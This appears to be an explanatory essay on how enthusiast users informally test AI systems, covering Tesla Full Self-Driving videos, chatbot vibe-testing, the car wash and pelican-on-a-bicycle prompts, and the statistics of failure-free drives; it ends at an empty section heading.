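# Enthusiast users as informal evaluators of AI systems

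## Who the amateur testers are and what their tests are used for

Enthusiast evaluators are users who test an AI system out of interest, without a formal protocol, and often publish the results. They film their cars driving themselves, ask chatbots trick questions, or give an AI agent a task and post a recording. Other users, and sometimes professionals, watch these tests.

In July 2021 Tesla released beta version 9 of Full Self-Driving (FSD), software that steers, brakes and accelerates a car while the driver supervises. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organisation, wanted to try it, but its own Tesla had not yet received the update. About 2,000 owners reportedly had it already (Loveday, 2021, *Sandy Munro Experiences Tesla FSD Beta 9 In Tesla Model Y*), so the organisation's experts watched owners' videos. They saw cars miss turns, scrape against bushes and head toward parked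 vehicles (Consumer Reports, *Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Software Used on Public Roads Lacks Safeguards*).

Jake Fisher, who directed the organisation's car testing, concluded from the videos that the system made driving neither safer nor less stressful. Missy Cummings, an automation researcher then at Duke University, thought the car clearly had trouble detecting or classifying objects, but that nobody could tell the exact problem from the videos alone.

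### Amateurs, professionals and people in between

The owners who had FSD in 2021 were an unusual sample of drivers. Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* reported that autumn that Tesla had picked them without taking applications, using undisclosed criteria, and that most seemed to be investors, fan-club presidents or otherwise loyal to the brand. They also sought out hard cases. One of them, Galileo Russell, tried five times to drive under the Seattle monorail, whose supports stand in the middle of the road, to see how version 10 performed. Others returned to the same awkward intersection after every update.

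Much of the testing that hobbyists do on chatbots is vibe-testing, which means judging a model by one's own prompts and criteria. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) surveyed 51 volunteers recruited through social media and found that 82% had done it. Almost half of the volunteers were AI experts, almost half were other technical people, and 6% were neither, so "amateur" describes how these people test better than it describes what they know. The same is true of software developers who try out agents on their own projects. They may understand the results very well but have run the test only once, without recording the settings.

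Some testers in each of these groups earn something from their tests. The great majority of the FSD testers Vice looked at posted referral links, which earned them benefits such as free charging when someone used one, on top of any advertising income. Testers with such incentives may still show a product's faults. Tesla mostly invited investors, analysts and influencers to its 2025 Robotaxi launch, and several attendees posted videos of the cars making mistakes (Fortune, 2025).

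Critics often use other people's tests instead of running their own. In Russell's monorail video, the car swerved into a right turn across a crosswalk, toward several pedestrians, and Russell braked and took the wheel. Taylor Ogan, a hedge fund owner, posted a clip of that moment, which went viral as evidence of danger. Ogan owned a Tesla with FSD, and David Zipper, a transport writer who also shared the clip, told Vice he had no financial stake in Tesla or its rivals, though Tesla's supporters tend to suspect such critics of betting against the company's shares.

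A newer group films the driver more than the car. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips of owners asleep, gaming or watching television while the software drives. These clips are also tests of a kind, mostly of how easily drivers can defeat the camera that checks whether they are watching the road.

All these people differ from professional evaluators partly in their access. Consumer Reports buys its cars from dealers and drives each for 2,000 miles before starting more than 50 formal tests. The early FSD testers had the software because Tesla let them have it, and most of those who refused Vice an interview were afraid of losing it. But they had it when Consumer Reports did not, and amateurs have this advantage in every field where developers release first to enthusiasts.

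The larger difference is in protocol. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers, rates how well driver-assistance systems keep drivers attentive. Under its *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), testers record the software version, run nearly every test three times, and reset the car between most trials by getting out, locking it and starting again. They discard and repeat any trial in which the driver touches the wheel at the wrong moment. An owner with a dashboard camera could follow the same steps, but hardly any would think to do so.

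A professional tester's income should not depend on whether the car does well. An amateur may want views, continued access, or a good outcome for a company whose shares and merchandise they own. A critic may want the company to do badly. These motives affect which recordings exist, though they don't make a recording false. Professional testers can also be careless. Rivals such as Waymo and Cruise told Consumer Reports that they used private tracks, trained safety drivers or both, but in 2018 an inattentive safety driver in an Uber test car failed to prevent the death of Elaine Herzberg.

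### The systems, and what it means to trust them

FSD is a Level 2 system under SAE's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, full automation. At Level 2, the car continuously controls both speed and steering under certain conditions while the driver monitors it (SAE Update, 2022). The driver must supervise throughout and remains responsible. This was still the case for FSD in August 2026, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). According to Lambert's *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback* (2026), Tesla now sells the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in the United States and as Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, where it changed the name after Germany called the old one misleading.

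A chatbot is a program that answers messages in ordinary language. Chatbots now use a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. A wrong answer does no harm until somebody believes it or acts on it, so there is usually time to check it.

An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using tools, files, accounts or a computer. It may have already sent an email or deleted a folder by mistake before the user reads about it. A Level 2 car is an intermediate case, since the driver can correct an error but may have a second or less to do it.

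A failure mode is a repeatable way in which a system goes wrong under identifiable conditions. A car scraping a bush once is a failure, which becomes a failure mode when somebody can specify the kind of bush, the kind of road and the software, and can make it happen again. Cummings cautioned, roughly, that the videos had not established failure modes.

The standard account of trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*. It treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that something will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour that may follow. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, called overtrust, leads people to misuse the system, while too little trust leads them to leave a useful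 system unused.

Their example of overtrust is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. For undertrust, which is easy to forget and makes dull video, they point to paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the potential benefit.

In practice, behaviour matters more than attitude, so calibrated trust here means relying on a system as much as its dependability in the situation justifies, and overtrust means relying on it more than that. The amount of use is weak evidence of overtrust by itself. TechSpot described an Uber driver who estimated using Tesla's driver assistance about 95% of the time. This need not be overtrust if the driver watches the road throughout, but even one nap at highway speed would be.

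Lee and See also distinguish two kinds of specificity in trust, both important for amateur tests. Trust has functional specificity when a person trusts particular functions to different degrees, and temporal specificity when it follows moment-to-moment changes in the system's capability. Selika Josiah Talbott, a former motor vehicle regulator who watched the 2021 videos for Consumer Reports, thought the right turns were fairly solid and the left turns "almost wild". An owner with well-calibrated trust would have relaxed a little on the right turns, taken over for the left ones, and reconsidered both after the next update. A general impression of how well the car drives doesn't help an owner make these decisions.

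### Finding a failure, estimating how often it happens, deciding whether to rely

People use amateur tests to find out that a failure exists, to estimate how often it occurs, and to decide whether to rely on the system for a given task today. These uses are easy to confuse because the same clip can serve all three.

One genuine recording is enough to show that a failure can happen, though it helps to know the software version and whether the system was really in control at the time. The sample can be heavily biased. If a tester picks the worst junction in the city, drives it forty times and discards thirty-nine uneventful runs, the remaining recording is still valid evidence of the failure. Russell's clip proved that version 10 could turn toward people in a crosswalk, however smoothly it drove elsewhere.

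The same habits make these tests unfit for estimating how often a system fails. Calculating a failure rate requires the total number of trials, miles or users, which testers seldom publish. Rafael Santoni, another early FSD tester, said that 90% or more of the time spent testing never appeared online because editing it would be too much work. Even when footage is left out for an innocent reason like this, viewers don't know what happened in it.

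The 2021 videos show how much an error rate depends on the denominator. Consumer Reports picked out one drive in which the car scraped a bush, took the wrong lane after a turn and headed straight for a parked car. If all 2,000 cars had driven a hundred miles a day for the first week, which is a generous assumption, they would have covered 1.4 million miles, and three errors would be about one every 470,000 miles. For that drive alone, the rate is three errors per trip. Neither figure is a good estimate, because the first assumes that no other car made an error, filmed or unfilmed, and the second treats one drive as typical of all drives. The fleet figure does give a lower bound on the error rate if the mileage guess is right, but the bound is too low to be of much use.

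To decide whether to rely on a system, a person needs to know roughly how often it fails, how bad a failure would be, whether there would be time to catch it, and whether the tester's conditions resemble their own. While Russell was praising version 10, Kim Paquette in Rhode Island was driving with the same software and having to intervene several times a minute. Both reports could be accurate, so a driver in another city could not have chosen between them by finding out which tester was more honest.

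Successful tests mislead people most when they infer other abilities from them. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people work with automated machines, told Vice about a friend who saw a clip of a Tesla moving over for a motorcycle and inferred all sorts of other things the car must be able to do. Casner's point was that the car does not sort the world into human categories, so passing one test is little evidence that it will pass similar tests, or even the same test tomorrow. The inference would be reasonable for a human driver, since someone who makes room for a motorcycle probably understands something about traffic.

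Critics can make the same mistake. Zipper told Vice that it would not matter if FSD drove safely 99% of the time if it steered toward oncoming traffic or a pedestrian the other 1%. This seems right about what risk is tolerable, and most people would probably set the limit far below 1%. But a viral clip cannot show how often FSD fails. It supports a more modest conclusion, that nobody should use this version near a crosswalk without watching closely. A single dangerous failure is often enough reason to keep supervising, though no single success would justify stopping.

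### What each side claims

Those who value amateur testing argue that users reach situations that no laboratory tests. Formal tests are deliberately narrow. The IIHS procedure calls for flat, straight roads in daylight and good weather so that results for different cars can be compared. Even a long road test leaves gaps. *Tesla's Full Self-Driving shows progress but safety and navigation concerns linger* (Cannon, 2026) reports that the firm AMCI Testing drove FSD for more than 1,000 miles in 2026, but only in fair weather, leaving rain and fog for later. Two thousand owners driving in their own towns will meet things that no engineer would have listed, such as a monorail above the road. Tesla published no data on the beta's performance in 2021, so even Zipper, a critic of the project, counted the videos among the best evidence available. A similar argument applies to chatbots. In the survey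 by Itzhak and colleagues, 86% of respondents had met a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested, although the fault might lie with the benchmark or the user.

This argument overlooks that users don't share everything they encounter, and what they keep to themselves helps nobody else. Russell, for example, deleted the monorail video after the fuss and promised to be more selective.

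The opposing claim is that published demonstrations teach people to trust the systems too much. In May 2024 an official of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, wrote to Tesla about seven posts it had shared, each showing a disengaged driver using FSD. The official warned that viewers might see the system as a chauffeur or robotaxi, BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported. Some of the posts were reposted YouTube videos, and commenters recommended FSD for driving home drunk or tired, according to Digital Trends. Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted a video in September 2026 of a 98-year-old who admits to not watching the road.

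Lee and See's review gives some support to the worry. People base their initial trust partly on indirect experience, including reputation and gossip, and how much this affects them depends on whether they can connect other people's situations with their own. A video of an ordinary car on an ordinary street makes that connection very easy, perhaps too easy. Still, the NHTSA letter gave a regulator's judgement of what posts *may* encourage and did not measure anyone's beliefs. Clips of sleeping owners show that some people overtrust FSD, but not that videos caused it. Months of uneventful driving could have had the same effect. AMCI's testers thought that smooth performance alone lulls drivers into supervising less.

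One tester told Vice anonymously that the videos show how bad the technology can be as well as how good, so that buyers know what they are getting. This fairly describes Russell's original upload, which included the near miss, but is less true of what Russell planned to post afterwards.

The claims about coverage and overtrust can both be true, because a community of testers could be very good at finding failures and still do real damage to decisions about whether to rely on a system. The damage may grow as the systems improve. Vice judged the testers of 2021 to be decent safety drivers, probably because the software was still so bad that they dared not look away, and Casner expected the danger to be greatest once people began to trust it.

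## How users build and judge their own tests

In February 2026 a Mastodon user, Kévin, asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away to wash a car. ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, which would have left the car at home. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Kévin's post about the test drew 943 comments on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers.

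Even to test a chatbot with a single question, a user has to decide on the task and the wording, what else the chatbot sees, which models to compare, how many times to ask, what counts as a good answer, and what to conclude. Changing any one of these choices can turn a pass into a fail, and a screenshot usually shows only two or three of them.

### The parts of a chatbot test

In a survey by Itzhak and colleagues, volunteers most often tested models by trying tasks from their own work and comparing two models' answers side by side. Some probed a model's writing style, gave it deliberately vague instructions, repeated a prompt to see whether the answer changed, or kept a favourite question for every new release. When judging answers, 92% looked at correctness, 59% at clarity and 41% at fit with their workflow. They most often thought that benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with fixed scoring)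 fail to measure workflow and style, which may explain why so many of them had used a model that felt different from its scores.

These volunteers were mostly technical, and 92% were daily users. Of these enthusiasts, 82% had vibe-tested a model, but the share among all chatbot users is probably much lower.

To see what testers do in public, the same researchers gathered 40 comparisons from YouTube reviews, Reddit threads, blogs and technology news. Each had to name a model, describe at least one concrete task and give a subjective judgement. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which the researchers chose by vibe-testing, picked out the individual tests, and the researchers checked them by hand. Because the researchers looked for variety, the collection shows what kinds of choices testers make but not how common each kind is.

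They sorted the choices into input and output dimensions. The input dimensions describe what the tester asks: the type of task, its complexity, any real-life setting, the role or audience specified, how much is left unsaid, how strict the constraints are, and whether the prompt includes material such as code or a document. The eleven output dimensions describe how the tester judges the answer: correctness, clarity, mental effort, tone, fit with the tester's work, friction (how hard it is to get the model to do what was asked), handling of ambiguity, consistency across repeats, trustworthiness, how human the model seems, and the comparison setup. The comparison setup is an odd inclusion because it describes the tester's method.

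Only correctness, consistency and trustworthiness matter much to whether a model is safe to rely on. A tester can prefer one model on every other criterion and still have no idea how often it makes things up.

The text around a question can matter more than the question. Jo, an independent researcher, ran into this by accident, when an interview-coaching program answered "drive" while every plain chatbot answered "walk". The program put several layers of instructions in front of each question. To find out which layer was responsible, Jo put the question to Claude Sonnet 4.5 twenty times under each of six set-ups:

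| What the model saw before the question | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| An instruction to act as an expert adviser | 0 |
| The same, plus facts about the user, including that the car was in the driveway | 6 |
| The adviser role, plus an instruction to set out situation, task, action and result | 17 |
| Role, facts and the four-step instruction | 19 |
| All of these plus simulated background documents | 20 |

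Making the model write down the purpose of the trip helped more than telling it where the car was, but this didn't work reliably inside longer prompts. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a follow-up, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 100 right answers out of 100 when it received the four-step instruction alone. When the same instruction was placed inside two longer prompts of the kind commercial products use, the model got 0 out of 20 right with one and 6 out of 20 with the other. So two people who type the same words into the same chatbot may be running different tests if one of them has saved personal instructions or is continuing an old conversation.

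Some amateurs do control for this. In *The Carwash Test*, chorrocks (2026) put a version of the question to twenty configurations of nine AI systems on a single day in March. The rules on the test's website require a new chat, one fixed prompt, no follow-up questions and no second attempt. They also require the tester to delete the chat after recording the result, so nobody can check the verdict later. The verdicts need checking because they depended on more than correctness. Six configurations passed, eight failed, and six gave the right answer at such length that chorrocks would not fully credit them. Twelve of the 20 configurations therefore answered correctly, twice the number that chorrocks passed.

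The rule against follow-ups also affects the results. When Jo's model answered wrongly with no instructions before the question, Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner was walking, and the model corrected itself 95% of the time. Jo admits that this is a leading question, but a user who finds the first answer odd may well ask something similar, and counting only first answers will make the model look worse than it does in conversation.

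*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich) shows the effect of repeating a test most clearly. It comes from Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models through one service. Eleven of the 53 models chose to drive, the correct answer, when asked once, but only 5 chose it every time when asked ten times. Perplexity's Sonar passed the single test but failed all ten repeats, while GLM-4.7 failed the single test but passed six repeats. GPT-5 passed the single test and seven of the ten repeats, so one genuine screenshot could have shown it either passing or failing.

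Wunderlich's write-up also includes a human baseline, which most people leave out. Rapidata, a partner firm, put the same two-way choice to 10,000 people, and 71.5% said drive. Some of the others presumably clicked without thinking or assumed the car was already at the car wash, which the wording doesn't rule out. Even so, a tester who believes any human would answer correctly will judge GPT-5's seven out of ten more harshly than one who compares it with the measured figure.

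The reasons behind an answer also matter. Sonar's one correct answer rested on the argument that walking 50 metres pollutes more than driving, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. A tester who recorded only the word "drive" would have given it full marks the first time. In the ten repeats, Sonar gave much the same argument but concluded that one should walk.

### Tests made to fit one user

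Most vibe-testers want to find out which model suits them rather than make one fail, so it is reasonable for prompts and criteria to vary from person to person. Itzhak and colleagues built an automated version of this kind of test to find out how much the variation matters.

The method starts from a short description of a user, such as a student with little Python experience who wants clear, well-explained code. A language model turns the description into a profile, which sets out how this user would phrase a request and gives each criterion for judging answers a weight from 1 to 5. For the student, clarity gets 5 and fit with workflow gets 2. A model then rewrites a standard programming exercise in the user's voice, with instructions to leave the task unchanged. Two models answer the rewritten exercise, and the benchmark's tests check whether their code works. If only one program works,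 the model that wrote it wins. Otherwise, an AI judge, told to take the user's point of view, chooses the better answer on each criterion. It compares the answers twice, in opposite orders, because AI judges can favour whichever comes first. The weighted choices determine the overall winner.

The researchers invented four users, from beginner to advanced developer, and ran four pairs of models through 100 exercises from a coding benchmark. As a control they also made neutral rewrites, which changed the wording of an exercise without adding anything about the user. These are the results for the two users at the extremes, as the percentage of comparisons that the first-named model won:

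| Models compared | User | Original prompt | Neutral rewrite | Personalised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B | Beginner | 3 | 6 | 77 |
| | Advanced | 91 | 93 | 58 |
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o | Beginner | 9 | 8 | 94 |
| | Advanced | 88 | 95 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemma 3 4B | Beginner | 48 | 44 | 93 |
| | Advanced | 66 | 69 | 70 |
| Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-14B | Beginner | 54 | 54 | 54 |
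| | Advanced | 38 | 40 | 54 |

On the original prompts, GPT-5.1 lost nearly every comparison for the beginner, even to GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller model. Judging from the answers, this may be because GPT-5.1 tended to give a short solution, while the smaller model explained itself at length like a tutor. GPT-5.1 did far better when the prompt made clear that a beginner was asking. The neutral rewrites barely changed the results, so rewording alone doesn't explain the improvement. Prompt length doesn't fully explain it either, since adding one to three words, such as asking for a "simple" function, raised GPT-5.1's share for the beginner from 3% to 16%.

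The simulated users were mostly choosing between two correct programs, so hardly any of this concerns which model writes working code. When the researchers counted a tie for every exercise that both models solved, GPT-5.1 tied with its two rivals in 93% or 94% of comparisons on the original prompts.

They were also simulated, which limits what we can conclude about people. An AI judge can show that a ranking depends on who is asking, provided that the same judge scores every version of the prompt. It can do this thousands of times, more consistently than tired humans would. But we would have to ask actual beginners to find out whether they share its preferences.

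The researchers' check on the AI judges gives mixed support. Six graduate students compared pairs of answers while imagining themselves as one of the users. They agreed with the AI judges 89% of the time on the original prompts but 50% of the time on the personalised ones, where they agreed with each other only 40% of the time. The AI judges were unanimous on those personalised items, which the researchers had picked partly for that agreement. The students found the long answers exhausting and sometimes skimmed. This doesn't refute the AI judges, because the sample was tiny and the students, like the judges, were standing in for the users. But it leaves the judges unconfirmed on the personalised prompts, which produced the interesting result.

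Another problem is that GPT-5.1 wrote the personalised prompts, was tested on them and helped judge the results. When the researchers removed the votes of judges that were also contestants, GPT-5.1's share against GPT-OSS-20B on personalised prompts stayed high for the beginner, at 72%, but fell from 58% to 40% for the advanced developer. In another run, Qwen3-32B wrote the prompts and GPT-5.1 did not judge, though GPT-OSS-20B still did. GPT-5.1's share for the beginner then rose from 4% to 40%, but it still lost more often than not. The direction of the effect therefore seems fairly secure, but which model a beginner should pick depends on the judges.

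A judge of this kind can rate an explanation as clear, but it can't discover, for example, that a student misunderstood the third line, copied the code anyway and trusted it too much afterwards. A real user's vibe-test might reveal that, usually some days later.

A personal test is also less useful to other people. A video reviewer may find out which of two models is better for their own work, but a viewer with different prompts and preferences could test both just as carefully and prefer the other one.

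### Questions put to every new model

Some testers give every model the same prompt, which makes successive releases easy to compare. Public voting leaderboards do not make this easy, because every voter brings a different question. Reusing a prompt also takes little time or effort, and the audience already knows what a good answer looks like.

The best-known early example is the question of how many times the letter r appears in "strawberry". In 2024 chatbots were notorious for answering two. Language models take in text as tokens, chunks that often contain several letters, so the question tests whether a model can work out the spelling of a word it doesn't receive letter by letter. Failing matters to anybody who wants help with a crossword, but it is very little evidence about whether the model can summarise a contract. Later models, especially those that write out intermediate steps before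 answering, usually count three. But one right answer doesn't show that a model can count letters, since the correct number now appears widely online. Asking about a longer, less discussed word would be more informative.

Simon Willison, a software developer who blogs about language models, tests them with the prompt "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". An SVG is a picture written as code that describes lines, curves and colours, so a model that only produces text can still attempt one. The model has to know roughly how a bicycle frame and a pelican are put together, and then place the pelican on the bicycle without seeing the result. In the 2025 talk *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison said he used a personal test because there had been 30 significant releases in six months and the usual scores and leaderboards had become less and less satisfying.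 Willison's blog has 155 posts tagged with the subject.

The drawings are now recognisable, and some of the rankings are surprising. Willison (2026) reported in a newsletter that in April 2026 Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, running on a laptop, drew a better pelican than Claude Opus 4.7, then Anthropic's flagship. Willison treats the test as a joke and would not conclude much from this result. A reader who sees only the headline might think it compares the two models overall, when it compares only two drawings.

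Drawings from the same model can vary considerably. In November 2026, Willison (2026) asked Meta's Muse Ember to draw a pelican at each of its six reasoning levels, which control how much the model works through a problem before answering. Quality did not rise with the level, and at "high", the third-highest setting, the model failed to return a complete file. Six drawings are too few to tell whether extra reasoning doesn't help with pelicans or chance differences between drawings hide the benefit.

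The car wash question is closer to everyday advice. It tests whether a model notices an unstated requirement when an obvious cue, here the short distance, points the other way. Newer models have had mixed success. In answers that Opper later published, Claude Opus 4.8 said to drive and GPT-5.5 said to walk. *The Carwash Test, Part II*, by chorrocks, reported in May that most models still failed. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* noted that some AI sceptics read such failures as confirmation that AI isn't very intelligent.

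A pass is harder to interpret than a failure. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may answer "drive" because it has accounted for the need to have the car at the car wash, or because it tends to recommend driving in general. A user can distinguish the two by asking about a trip to the same car wash to buy a gift card. A model that answered "drive" for the first reason should now answer "walk".

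They built 100 such pairs, in which a tiny edit removes the hidden requirement and reverses the sensible answer. In one pair the edit turns a couch into a lamp. For each model they measured how often it chose the cautious action (driving, in the car wash case) when the requirement applied, and how often it still did so when the requirement was gone. Subtracting the second proportion from the first gives a score they call selectivity:

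S = P(cautious action | requirement present) − P(cautious action | requirement absent)

A model that always says drive gets every original question right and has a selectivity of zero. In July 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of ten models on the questions with the requirement present, answering all of them correctly. But it also chose the cautious action 18% of the time when there was no need, so it ranked fourth by selectivity, at 0.82. GPT-5.4 scored 0.61. Human raters scored 0.87, which slightly overstates their performance because their ratings also decided which pairs stayed in the set.

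An earlier part of the same study shows that a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and measured how strongly seven models favoured walking or driving. Six favoured walking at short range and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres, although the car has to be at the car wash whatever the distance. GPT-OSS-120B favoured driving throughout, but the strength of its preference also varied with distance, and it barely favoured walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away. Its correct answer on the car wash came largely from a weaker tendency to favour walking in general. In Wunderlich's test, which used a different format, the same model chose to drive only once in ten attempts.

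### What happens when a test becomes famous

A model can get the answer to a famous question in several ways. Discussion of the question, including the answer and an explanation of the trick, ends up in the text that developers collect for training. A developer may also train a model on the question or on similar tasks, perhaps to avoid a public failure at launch. A chatbot with web search can look the answer up. The car wash post dates from 15 February 2026. Later that month, a commenter in the forum discussion of *“Car Wash” test with 53 models* asked Google's AI search whether it had heard of a car wash question that most AI systems get wrong. It identified the viral test and explained why models fail it.

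A model that has memorised an answer should fail when the question changes slightly. One that has practised on similar tasks should manage close variants but do worse on distant ones, and one that relies on search should fail when search is off. A model that has drawn thousands of animals on vehicles may really have become better at drawing them, so this practice is not necessarily cheating. But users can then no longer infer from a good pelican that the model draws well in general or is generally capable, which was the purpose of the test.

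Developers know about the pelican. Google showed one on screen during its 2025 developer conference. Willison took that as a hint to find another test, but he has kept the pelican and occasionally tried other animals on other vehicles. One sceptical reader asked the Qwen model that had beaten Claude for a sloth on a skateboard, and the result was barely recognisable.

Spot checks like these are hard to interpret, since a sloth may just be harder to draw. Castillo (2026) tested the question more systematically in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?*. According to Willison (2026), Castillo combined eight animals with six vehicles and ran each of the 48 prompts three times through seven models, producing 1,008 drawings that two other models helped grade. The grid shows how well a model draws pelicans on other vehicles and other animals on bicycles. If it draws both moderately well but a pelican on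 a bicycle superbly, targeted training is a good explanation. The grid can't detect training on animals riding vehicles in general, because every combination would then improve together.

The easiest variants of the car wash question change the distance or swap the car wash for a petrol station. These catch a model that has memorised the exact sentence but may miss one that has learned to answer "drive" whenever a car wash comes up. The gift card version catches the second kind, which is why Li and colleagues think their paired scoring partly discounts any help the models got from the viral post. They also tested for the same weakness with less famous questions. When asked about going across the street to have new tyres put on a car, models recommended driving only 46% of the time on average. Across all the questions where something had to be physically present, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini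 3.1 Pro were right every time and GPT-5.4 was right 47% of the time. The amateurs had found a real weakness that extended well beyond their own question, though some models no longer showed it.

Another defence is to keep the prompt private. This keeps it out of training data reasonably well, although the owner of the service being tested may keep the conversation. But nobody else can repeat the test, and the audience has to trust the tester's account of both the question and the answer.

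The remaining option is to write harder questions, but this also distorts the results. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) produced 1,145 questions modelled on the car wash question, in which people try to light a lighter 50 metres under water, fill an electric car with petrol or buy umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain. Each question includes numbers and practical details that can lead the model to start calculating instead of noticing that the plan is impossible. The best of 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. But the researchers kept a question only if a strong model had failed it, and rewrote those it passed. They therefore present the result as a way to expose weaknesses, not as an estimate of how often models fail in ordinary use.

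Li and colleagues assembled a broader set of 142 everyday questions with hidden requirements. Fourteen models averaged 84% overall, but 62% on questions of the car wash type. The two studies used different models and scoring, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from how each team chose its questions. An amateur who tries different tricks until a chatbot fails is choosing questions much as Wu and colleagues did, usually without counting the tricks that didn't work.

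## What a run without failures can show

Around New Year 2026, David Moss, a Tesla owner from Washington state, finished a drive across the United States without taking over from FSD. CleanTechnica's *A Tesla Completes Coast-to-Coast Journey Driving Itself the Whole Way* (2026) reports that the car, a Model 3, covered the 2,732.4 miles from Los Angeles to Myrtle Beach, South Carolina, in two days and 20 hours. According to Teslarati, a Tesla news site, Moss posted that the car had also parked itself at the charging stations, and later added that there had been no close calls.

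Tesla's *A Cross Country Trip with Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* (2026) presents the trip as a demonstration of FSD's reliability. The trip shows that the car can drive that far without help. But reliability depends on how often the car fails, and a run without failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate.

### The limit that a clean run sets

Suppose FSD fails on average r times per mile, at the same rate on every mile, and that a failure on one mile makes a failure on the next neither more nor less likely. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is then 1 − r, and the chance of driving m miles in a row is (1 − r) multiplied by itself m times. For small r this is almost exactly exp(−rm). The higher the failure rate, the luckier a driver must be to finish a long run without one. By convention, statisticians often stop believing in luck at 5%, which gives

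exp(−rm) = 0.05, so rm = −ln(0.05) ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/m.

For Moss's 2,732 miles, the limit is about one failure every 910 miles. If FSD really needed a takeover that often, one attempt in twenty at this trip would still succeed. (This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that FSD does better than one in 910, which would also depend on what one believed before the trip.)

That is nowhere near good enough for a driver to stop watching, but it is evidence of progress. By owners' counts, version 13 needed a safety-critical takeover every 340 to 500 miles. At one every 400 miles, only about one attempt in 900 would be completed without one. So version 14 was very probably better on this sort of trip, unless a great many owners tried it and only the one who succeeded posted about it.

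*Business Insider* checked the telemetry and travel logs of Moss's car and confirmed more than 11,000 miles without manual input between 25 November and 31 December, according to Guessing Headlights' *Tesla Driver Logs 11,000 Miles Without Touching the Wheel*. By July 2026 Moss was reporting 20,000 miles, according to SlashGear's *This Tesla Drove Itself For 20K Miles With Zero Human Intervention Involved*. Taken at face value, 20,000 miles without a failure lower the limit to one failure every 6,700 miles.

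The formula treats every mile as alike, so its result can mislead. A run without failures limits only the total number of failures one should have expected along the way, to at most about three. If 100 of Moss's 2,732 miles were on city streets, all three expected failures could fall on those miles, and the trip would be compatible with a failure every 33 city miles. The 100-mile figure is invented, but any drive across the country in under three days must be mostly highway.

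Moss also chose which roads to drive. DIY Wrap Club, a car-wrapping site that profiled the trip, describes Moss avoiding places known to force a takeover, such as border checkpoints, and adding miles rather than risk resetting the counter. AGI Friday, a newsletter, quotes a post by people who brought a charger out to Moss's car because they "didn’t want to risk any non-FSD mileage". None of this is cheating, and anybody would do it with a record at stake, but most owners have to drive the roads between home and work, whatever those are like. A driver protecting a streak also has a reason to wait a moment longer before braking.

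In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2025) quotes Lorenzo Strigini, who says the calculation assumes that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Tesla changes the system every few weeks, and Moss's car had received its version, 14.2.1.25, only 12 days before Teslarati's report. Miles driven before an update count toward the limit only if the new software is no worse than the old, which is often what owners want to find out.

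A second crossing without failures partly answers the objection about routes. A few weeks after Moss's trip, a team led by Alex Roy went from Los Angeles to New York in winter, also without touching the controls, according to the car magazine The Drive. The magazine had pointed out that Moss's route avoided northern weather. If the two trips were about equally long, together they lower the limit to one failure every 1,800 miles.

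In an earlier attempt, in September 2025, Justin Demaree, who posts as Bearded Tesla Guy, and a friend set out from San Diego for Jacksonville, Florida, in a nearly new Model Y. They crashed about 60 miles into the trip, according to InsideEVs, a news site about electric cars. They had hit debris in the road, which Electrek, another such site, described as easy to avoid.

FSD need not have improved between September and December, because an average of one failure every 1,500 miles would fit both the September failure and Moss's trip. One failure after 60 miles is compatible with a wide range of failure rates. If failures came every 16 miles on average, there would be a 2.5% chance of getting as far as 60, and if they came every 2,400 miles, there would be a 2.5% chance of failing so soon. Any average between those two is plausible at the usual 95% level. For Moss's trip, any average from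 910 miles up is plausible at the same level.

The rates probably weren't equal, since Moss had newer software, and the two trips don't measure quite the same thing. Moss's count of zero covers takeovers of every kind, whereas Demaree's trip ended because nobody took over in time. The crash shows that Demaree's version could drive into debris with two people in the front seats.

### Why no owner can test for deaths

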